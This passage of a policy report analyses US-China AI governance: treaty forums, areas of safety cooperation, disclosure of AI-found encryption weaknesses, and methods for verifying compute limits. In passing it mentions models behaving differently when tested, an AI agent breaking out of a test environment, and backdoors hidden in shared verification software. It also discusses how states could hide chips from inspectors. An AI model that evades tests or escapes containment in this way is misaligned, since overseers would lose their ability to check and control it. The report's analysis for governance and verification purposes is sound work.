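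China and the United States both take part in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The talks are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and work by consensus, so either country, or Russia, can block a treaty. The United States has argued that the existing law of war is enough. China says it supports a ban, but only on weapons that meet several conditions at once, including that nobody can switch them off and that they learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China.

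The two countries' votes in the UN General Assembly show the same reluctance. The United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but voted against a similar one in 2025, while China abstained both times. The two governments have found it easier to promise each other human control of nuclear weapons than to accept a wider rule that other countries would help write.

### The Manchester Compact

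Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the G20 to bring both powers into one agreement. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027. In September 2026 Burnham was already presenting it as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI which improves itself without human direction might be close, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" in response. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

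- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

UK AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He had asked the institute to publish its letter to him about the risks. In it, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

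The first guardrail should be the easiest to agree on. Xi called for AI to stay under human control when he met Trump in November, and Bessent says Trump accepts the principle for military action. Quick reporting of incidents overlaps with the channel the two countries have already agreed to set up, though the Compact would have to define "quick". A bill now before the British parliament, for example, would give operators of essential services 24 hours to report a serious cyberattack.

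Independent checks will be much harder. A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to open its unreleased models to a British institute that tested Kimi K3 jointly with the American government. The American companies have admitted outside evaluators, but voluntarily and on their own terms. The last guardrail raises the problem of open weights, since a developer can't control who gets a model once it is published. A Compact rule that seriously addressed this problem would demand far more of China's leading laboratories than of America's, and Beijing could fairly object that it favored the United States.

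The G20 has about the right membership for the purpose. It includes China and the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and India, as well as Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, three of WAICO's larger signatories. But it works by consensus, cannot enforce what it agrees, and cannot count on American participation. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the others adopted a declaration without it. The most likely result in 2027 is a statement on human control that everyone signs, perhaps with voluntary testing standards attached. That would still improve on New Delhi if the standards were specific enough for a company to fail them.

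### Do overlapping bodies help or hurt?

Political scientists have long debated, in other fields, whether it is better to spread an issue across many institutions. Robert Keohane and David Victor (2011) defended the loose collection of institutions that deals with climate change because they thought it could adapt faster than a single treaty and let groups of countries go ahead where they agreed. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs (2007) had argued that such fragmentation mainly serves powerful states, which can take each issue to whichever body suits them and leave when it no longer does.

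The record on AI offers some support for Keohane and Victor. When the United States refused to sign in Paris, the summits continued, and the United States came back a year later. When it withdrew its backing from the International AI Safety Report, the work continued with other governments' support. If a single organisation had run all of this, one American or Chinese refusal could have stopped everything.

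Weak rules are not yet much of a danger, because there are hardly any rules to weaken. The closest to a binding international agreement is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The United States signed it in 2024 and China has not, and by August 2026 nobody had ratified it, according to Magliveras. The current problem with having so many bodies is that each power can cite its own work as proof that it cooperates. The United States can point to the testing network and China to WAICO, but neither has to face the other's experts there. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by the World Internet Conference, argues that fragmentation makes cooperation harder and recommends a framework centred on the UN. Chinese officials say they want the same, which seems inconsistent with founding a separate organisation outside the UN. Small countries also struggle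 to take part, since few of them can send people who understand AI to nine sets of meetings.

Choosing the weakest rules would become a problem if an international body began to require tests before a model's release. In Shanghai, Guterres called for mutually recognised standards on testing, risk and liability. If the testing network required a hard test for hacking ability, WAICO required an easy one, and every country accepted either certificate, developers would take the easy test and the hard one would protect nobody.

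Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, a country must accept another's certificate that an aircraft is airworthy, but only if the rules behind it are at least as strict as the international minimum. The United States and China both belong to the UN agency that sets this minimum. A similar arrangement for AI could leave testing to separate institutes in each bloc, as long as Washington and Beijing had agreed on a minimum standard. Of the existing bodies, the G20 is the most plausible place for them to negotiate it.

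## What can rivals cooperate on without helping each other compete?

The United States and China can most safely cooperate on risk-management standards, definitions of an AI incident and ways to check each other's claims. None of this requires either side to reveal how it makes its models good. Joint testing is riskier, especially when it covers hacking and weapons capabilities, and sharing unpublished alignment methods is riskier still. Scientists from both countries already agree on a long list of research priorities, but have had much less success getting governments and companies to act on them.

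### Four questions to ask first

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest judging a joint project by four possible harms:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose sensitive information, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give someone a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

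Either of the first two harms can occur without the other. If an American laboratory taught a Chinese one a training method it already used, the gap between them would shrink but the frontier would not move. Inventing a new method together would advance the frontier but might not change the gap.

A Cold War example does well on all four counts. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of "permissive action links", devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. American officials could explain the idea without revealing anything important about their weapons, and an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war that killed Americans too.

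Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of AI safety and found standards and verification easier to share than testing and infrastructure. They did not rate alignment research (making a model pursue what its developers intend) or interpretability research (working out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour). The last two rows of the table cover these two areas, using the same questions.

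| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-management standards | Unlikely | Unlikely | Avoidable | Small, but a country could steer the rules |
| Verification methods | Mostly unlikely | Mostly unlikely | Possible during inspections | Possible through hidden flaws |
| Shared testing | Indirect | Possible through testing tricks | Depends on the subject | Possible in joint tests |
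| Shared computers and software | Possible | Limited | Possible | Possible through misuse or tampering |
| Alignment | Often | Likely if the method is unpublished | Training methods | Small |
| Interpretability | Sometimes | Small on open-weight models | Small on open-weight models | Small |

Standards are a good area for cooperation because setting them mostly means writing down what both sides already know. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how well a company should guard its model weights, without either describing its own defences. The main risk is political. World Trade Organization rules push countries towards international standards, and Bucknall and colleagues say this has given China cover to make foreign companies follow standards that Chinese interests had pushed through a UN telecommunications body. They regard such cases as exceptions, but the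 same thing could happen with AI standards.

Verification research is also suitable for cooperation, for a similar reason. Rivals can't use a method for confirming how much compute a company used in a training run to train a better model. Inspections could still reveal more than intended, and a Chinese laboratory with smuggled Nvidia chips would have a reason to refuse them. A country that helped write the checking software could also hide a flaw in it so that it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

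Whether rivals can safely share tests depends mostly on what the tests measure. They can safely compare how often models give biased answers, but a good hacking test may contain secrets about real systems, and developers can use its scores to train better hacking models. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Sharing the software that runs tests, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI), is safer than sharing these techniques.

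Alignment research is the least suitable area for cooperation between rivals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. This method made models less likely to give harmful answers, but it also made chatbots much more useful. A company that shared its current version of the method would give competitors part of what its customers pay for.

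Interpretability research is easier to share because many good Chinese models have open weights. Researchers anywhere can study the internals of Kimi K3 and discuss what they find with Chinese colleagues without exposing a closed American model. Chinese researchers can't do the same with Claude or GPT, so for now this kind of work reveals more about Chinese models than American ones.

### Doesn't safety work help the rival anyway?

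The main objection to cooperation is that improvements in safety are often also improvements in capability. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer, but it is also a better product and a better weapon. Human feedback and step-by-step prompting are both good evidence of this overlap.

One reply is that the objection applies strongly to sharing alignment methods but only weakly to agreeing on how quickly to report an incident. Another is that laboratories publish much of their safety research, and refusing to work with Chinese scientists doesn't stop them from reading it. Bucknall and colleagues add that if a project would make AI dangerously more capable, a country may have reason not to pursue it even alone.

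The reply that matters most is that a leader can gain from making its rival safer. In the illustrative game used earlier, leading is worth 1, an even outcome is worth 0.7 and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both sides. Suppose the leader has a safety method that would cut the catastrophe risk from its rival's AI from r to r′, but that sharing it has a probability c of turning the lead into an even outcome. Sharing is worthwhile if

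c < (r − r′) / (0.3 × (1 − r′)).

If the method cuts the rival's risk from 20% to 10%, the leader should share it unless the chance of losing its lead is more than 37%. If it cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, that limit drops to about 3%. So two officials who agree on how much a method would help China could still disagree about sharing it, because one thinks AI is much more dangerous than the other does.

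Bucknall and colleagues also argue that shared infrastructure could make a rival's progress easier to see. This argument seems less convincing, since a government could do its sensitive work on other computers.

The safest projects may also be the least useful, which is a harder problem for supporters of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately assess risks and leave benefits for later work. A common glossary would easily pass their test, but it wouldn't stop an AI agent from attacking a hospital. A shared method for keeping agents inside a test environment might prevent such an attack, but it would raise more of their concerns.

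### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has tried to find out what researchers from rival countries would agree to work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 with 13 countries, and the participants' updated consensus followed in July.

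Contributors to the new edition included people from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Others came from Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes. The list of contributors includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which make most of the strongest Chinese open-weight models, and nobody from CAISI. The meeting therefore brought together many of the right scientists, but not the companies and officials who would have to act on some of its most important recommendations.

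The 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them in use. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures, because misuse and accidents had grown despite efforts to prevent them. Its priorities include:

- tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested
- tests of whether people could retrain an open-weight model to do harm
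- shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data
- shared reporting of serious hacking incidents involving AI
- hardware that lets a company or country prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets

The participants in Singapore call some of this work an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors lose little by sharing it. They include risk thresholds, verification, risk-management standards and some evaluations. They are somewhat more hopeful about evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues were, but both groups could be right, since the participants include only some evaluations. They did not settle which government would see the questions in a test for biological weapons.

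The consensus compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. A crash makes people nervous about flying in general, so both companies benefit from preventing accidents. The same is true of AI to some extent, because a disaster caused by a Chinese model would probably bring stricter rules for American ones.

The comparison with aviation works well for standards and many accident reports, but less well for dangerous capabilities. A detailed account of how an AI agent broke out of a test could help someone repeat it, whereas a report on a faulty aircraft door doesn't help anyone attack other planes. Boeing and Airbus also answer to regulators that work closely together and require them to report serious defects, but no regulator plays that role between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

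The Singapore Consensus, a nonbinding research agenda, points out that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better research won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use it. The agenda may influence what governments and foundations fund, but there is little public evidence yet that any laboratory has changed its plans because of it.

### What scientists already do together

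The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first one in 2023. Each of the first four meetings ended with a public statement.

| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
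| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons, serious cyberattacks and deception |
| Venice, September 2024 | Plans for AI emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, and red lines that others can check |

Governments have not turned these red lines into binding international limits, and AI models have since become much better at hacking. The dialogues have had more effect on research. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting as one reason they consider verification a promising area for cooperation. All four of the original convenors also sit on the Singapore Consensus steering committee, so these documents agree partly because the same few people were involved.

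Other unofficial talks are closer to government. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019 and have produced a joint glossary of AI terms. Participants discussed limits on military AI years before Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, though it is unclear whether the talks influenced that agreement. In July and October 2023, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva. The leading Chinese AI companies did not take part, and no public agreement followed.

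Despite their governments' rivalry, researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than those in any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Gallo and colleagues find that the two countries write fewer joint papers than expected, but the findings are compatible because Gallo's team adjusted for how much research each country produces. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and stayed ahead through the last year with complete data. Most American safety research, however, has no foreign co-author.

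The best-known joint paper appeared in *Science* in May 2024. In it, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Zhang and others warned about extreme risks and repeated the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety. No leading company is known to have met that target.

The international scientific report that Bengio chairs involves many more people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026) calls it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far.

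Shared tests are much rarer. In late 2024 Singapore organised an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries, including China, tested several language models for cultural bias. They found it more easily in regional languages than in English. The exercise was useful, but cultural bias was among the least sensitive subjects the organisers could have chosen. There is no public record of a Chinese institute testing a frontier model for hacking or biological risks together with CAISI or UK AISI.

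Commercial rivals have gone further than governments. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's publicly available models to find problems that their own tests might have missed. Neither had to hand over an unreleased model. An American laboratory could test Chinese models in the same way fairly easily, since their weights are public. But for a Chinese laboratory to test American models, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give it access to services that they don't offer in China.

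### A hard case: weaknesses in encryption

In late 2026, American laboratories had to decide what to say publicly about a threat to encryption that China also faces. *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026) explains that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect data on the internet and let websites prove their identity. Both rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. China has its own national encryption standards, but one of the main ones, SM2, also uses elliptic curves.

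Researchers have known for decades that a large quantum computer could break these systems, so they have developed post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Many organisations have put off switching to it because switching is expensive and the threat seemed distant.

AI made the threat to encryption seem closer. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) report that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, but they said that the new post-quantum standards were safe and that the public faced no immediate threat. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google reported similar but more limited progress. None of the three companies had broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing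 power.

Anthropic had published earlier findings quite freely. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them gave criminals nothing to exploit. The newer findings concern systems that people depend on every day.

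The companies took them to the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency, which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, responded with a public warning. It advised operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (NSA, 2026). Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day, while American officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the apparently mixed messages confused even cybersecurity experts, and that Bitcoin fell sharply.

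### Should the research have stopped?

VandeHei reports that the Trump administration also asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results and use them to make progress on breaking encryption. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed the accounts of a pause.

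Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing such research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a weakness in a system people use, because defenders need time to respond. But she argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

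The laboratories sided with her in a joint statement on 5 December, which cites her article and announces no pause. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

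The longer a weakness like this is kept secret, the more likely someone else is to discover it. If the chance of discovery were 5% each month, to take an invented figure, it would be about 30% over the seven months to the end of June 2027 and 84% over three years. Moving quickly therefore protects people much more than keeping the secret for a long time. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that the real monthly chance isn't tiny.

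Goldwasser's argument is weaker when the concern is theft. A pause wouldn't stop Chinese researchers from discovering the method themselves, but it would leave less for Chinese spies to steal. If stealing the method is much easier than finding it, each further American result adds to the danger. Tighter security is a reasonable answer if it works against a determined government.

### What could Washington tell Beijing?

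The four questions give different answers for different parts of the discovery.

| Information | Value to defenders | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | High, because it tells them to hurry | Some, because it tells them there is something to find |
| Which systems it affects | High, because they can replace those first | Considerable, because it narrows the search |
| How the attack works | Low, once a safe replacement exists | Very high |
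| What to use instead | Very high | None |

Defenders can protect themselves without knowing the method, by switching to a replacement. That makes this case easier than many AI dangers, such as a model that can design a virus, where no replacement is available. The companies and the NSA told everyone, including China, that a problem existed and what to use instead, but they kept the method secret and were vague about which systems it affected. A private warning to Beijing could have named those systems, but that would have helped Chinese codebreakers narrow their search. The companies' statement mentions reporting the weaknesses to the US government and to no one else.

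China would also have to trust the advice. Documents leaked in 2013 led many cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had hidden a backdoor in an American standard for generating random numbers. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether an urgent American recommendation to change encryption was another attempt to plant a backdoor.

China is choosing its own post-quantum standards through an open international competition. It launched the competition in February 2025 and published 119 proposals in September 2026 for researchers anywhere to attack, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). In the first two months, a team from Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China compiled 556 security findings. Chinese AI models helped with 63 of them, including 25 that the researchers rated critical,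 and a Z.ai model contributed to 56 of the 63. Shanghai AI Laboratory used its own model to find weaknesses in three proposals and reported them to the designers.

This is one of the best recent examples of useful joint work. Nobody relies on the proposed systems yet, so publishing a flaw does no harm, and outsiders can look for backdoors. It also lends some limited support to Goldwasser's view that American laboratories can't keep this kind of research to themselves. The support is limited because finding mistakes in new, untested proposals is much easier than finding a weakness in mathematics that experts have studied for decades.

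The American method will remain sensitive even after both countries switch to new encryption, because anyone who recorded messages under the old encryption could use the method to read them years later. Intelligence agencies in both countries have surely kept a great many of these messages. The NSA therefore has a reason to keep the method secret long after it has stopped threatening bank accounts.

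## Could an agreement on advanced AI be verified?

Inspectors could probably verify a limit on very large training runs, but only if both governments let them into data centres and spent several years developing the inspection equipment. They could check only part of a promise to test models before release, and almost none of a promise to keep people in control of military launches. Hidden chips are the hardest problem in verifying a limit on training. The problem gets worse every year because developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability.

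### What could an outsider observe?

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by how well countries could verify them now and after five years of serious effort. They found that countries can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years. They thought countries could do very little to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons now, and only somewhat more after that effort.

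| Promise | What an outsider could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on training size | Large buildings, power use and chip sales | Small sites, and what the chips in a known site are calculating |
| Tests before release | The release, the test report and, for open-weight models, the weights | Models that a company uses only internally |
| No autonomous military launch | Official policy, and perhaps some exercises | The software that determines whether a person has to approve |

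Open weights make promises about testing easier to check. An evaluator could compute a digital fingerprint of the model it tests, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Once the developer published the weights, anyone could compute the fingerprint again and see whether it matched. Users of a closed model see only its answers, so inspectors would need equipment inside the company's data centres to confirm that the company was running the tested version. Neither check covers the weeks in which a company's own staff use a model before release. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

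The military promise is much harder to check. A missile launcher looks the same whether or not its software waits for an officer's approval, and an update can change that in minutes. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the November understanding would work. No army is likely to let a rival read the code that controls its weapons, so each side would have to trust that the other has its own reasons to keep a person in charge.

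### How many chips does a training run need?

Researchers have worked most on verifying limits on training size, because a large run needs thousands of physical chips. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, about 40% of its maximum with 16-bit numbers. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so

chip-days = operations / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400).

A training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100,000 chips for the same time. A violator could complete the larger run with 10,000 chips in under ten months, so inspectors can't look only for the very largest sites.

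*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared chips are doing what their owner says, and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips. Some methods for doing this are much closer to ready than others.

| Method | Access it needs | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Ready | Miss small data centres |
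| Electricity records | Help from power companies | Ready | Some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand |
| Counting chips on site | Entry to data centres | Ready | Doesn't show what the chips are doing |
| Power meters and network taps | Equipment inside data centres | Small pilots | Cheats may find ways to fool them |
| Security features in chips | New or modified chips | Years away | Both sides must trust the chip's maker |
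| Whistleblowers and interviews | Protection for staff | Ready | Depends on how loyal the staff are |

### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because only a few companies make the most advanced processors, memory and lithography machines. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore follow most new chips from the factory to a data centre.

Nobody has a complete list of the advanced AI chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million of them. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but matched only 15% of the 20.2 million to specific buildings. It looked only for very large sites, so a wider search would find more. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips could remain unaccounted for.

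A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not moved to Beijing, provided nobody had copied the key. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks on a chip's location, user and use, but warns that the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology even for its present checks.

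Satellite images work well for finding large data centres, which have distinctive cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. This is a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

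Electricity records have a similar limit. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one, but perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is too many. Foreign inspectors in China would also get their figures from the government they were checking, because the state owns the main grid companies.

A government trying to hide a data centre could disguise the cooling or build underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could put data centres under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them.

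### Checking what known chips are doing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. That would catch a country moving chips to a secret site, but it wouldn't distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work for customers.

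Inspectors could check the work itself without seeing the model, by repeating small parts of it:

1. During training, the operator saves the code, the data and regular snapshots of the weights.
2. It immediately gives inspectors a fingerprint of each item. The fingerprints don't reveal the contents, but they stop the operator from changing them later.
3. The inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random.
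4. A small computer cluster, which both countries guard, repeats those stretches from one snapshot and compares the result with the next.
5. Power meters and taps on the network cables measure how much work the whole data centre did, so the operator can't simply leave a secret run out of the records.

The inspectors would learn only whether the records match, and they would not have to repeat much of the run. If an operator had faked 5% of the stretches, inspectors who repeated 60 stretches would have a 95% chance of catching at least one fake.

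Several parts of this system don't exist yet. Nobody has built a cluster that both countries trust, and Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might design code and data to pass the checks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two early trials. Amodo, a hardware company with a commercial interest in the subject, is testing network taps and repeated computations on a single rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack verification devices on racks of H100 servers, and the team publishes both failures and successes. Both trials are far smaller than a cluster of 100,000 chips.

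A simpler proposal, from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), relies on companies' own records. Each company would log all its computing and disclose the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, an agreement cuts that share from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version too easily, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

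An error of 6% couldn't hide a failure to make such a large cut, but it could hide a medium-sized training run. If 6% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips went unrecorded, that would equal the work of 6,000 chips, which could do 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. Verification can therefore be much weaker for a rule about how a company divides its computing than for a ban on every run above a low threshold.

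### People and research

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. If 200 people knew about the project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be only 18%. These chances would be lower for a real project, because governments choose people for loyalty and punish those who talk.

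*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering whistleblowers money, as well as asylum for themselves and their families. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum would probably matter more than money to an engineer in a secret Chinese laboratory, who would have to leave the country to be safe.

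Scher also proposes permanent inspectors inside leading AI companies, like those who have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. For suspected secret sites, he points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection anywhere at short notice. The country can't refuse the inspection, but no member has ever demanded one, so such a power may be less useful in practice than it appears.

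Research on better training methods is much harder to monitor than training itself. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than eight H100s to develop, according to a study that Scher cites. No inspector could find every group of eight chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to run tests on more chips, which are easier to detect.

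### The most detailed draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose leaders think superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, has drafted a treaty to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt, possibly for decades, until developers can proceed safely.

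| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are very low. DeepSeek V4 Pro's main training phase took nearly ten times as many operations as the draft would allow. Koopmanschap and Barten list three more permissive proposals, which would ban training runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations.

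Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Each country would also give a joint technical body the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and update the list at least every 90 days. Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

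The limit of 16 chips is consistent with the limits on training. Assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The drafters want chips kept in declared sites because current chips can't report reliably on themselves. They expect chips that can do so securely to take another two to five years to develop. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors couldn't establish.

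Countries could adopt the treaty in stages, starting with measures to share information and build confidence. The 120-day search could also be staged, with monitoring starting at sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and at those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. That would give intelligence agencies time to improve their searches, but governments could use the same time to hide smaller groups of chips.

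Enforcement would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. Countries outside the treaty couldn't buy AI chips from its members. If these measures failed, members could use other means to disrupt a forbidden project. The United States and China would initially form the whole executive council and would have to agree on its decisions, so if one cheated, punishing it would in practice be up to the other. As with deterrence by sabotage, carrying out the threat would mean attacking a nuclear-armed rival.

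### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty, that the treaty would give up America's lead, and that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector. This argument will persuade people who think superintelligence is close, but others will see a treaty with large and certain drawbacks that guards against a speculative danger.

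Another objection is that the chips would still exist. A country with 100,000 chips in one place could expel the inspectors and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, which leaves very little time for sanctions. Destroying the chips and the factories would give a decade or more of warning, but people would lose the AI services they already use. The drafters chose to keep the chips and rely on quick enforcement.

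The ban on research is probably the most controversial part. The drafters say they dislike it too, but argue that without it, better methods would steadily make the limits on training useless.

### A threshold that has to keep falling

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ operations would have to fall after t years to

10²⁶ / 6^t

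to catch the same capability. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year.

| Years | Threshold at sixfold | Chips needed for 29 days | Threshold at threefold | Chips needed for 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 17,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 460 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 |

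At the faster, sixfold rate, the number of chips falls below 10,000, where satellite detection becomes unreliable, after about 15 months. At the slower rate, this takes about 25 months. A ban on research would help if people obeyed it. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the same fall would take nearly 13 years at the faster rate, even with 10% of the effort remaining. But a ban may become harder to enforce, because AI systems may soon do much of this research and a secret copy of a model is harder to find than a secret team of scientists.

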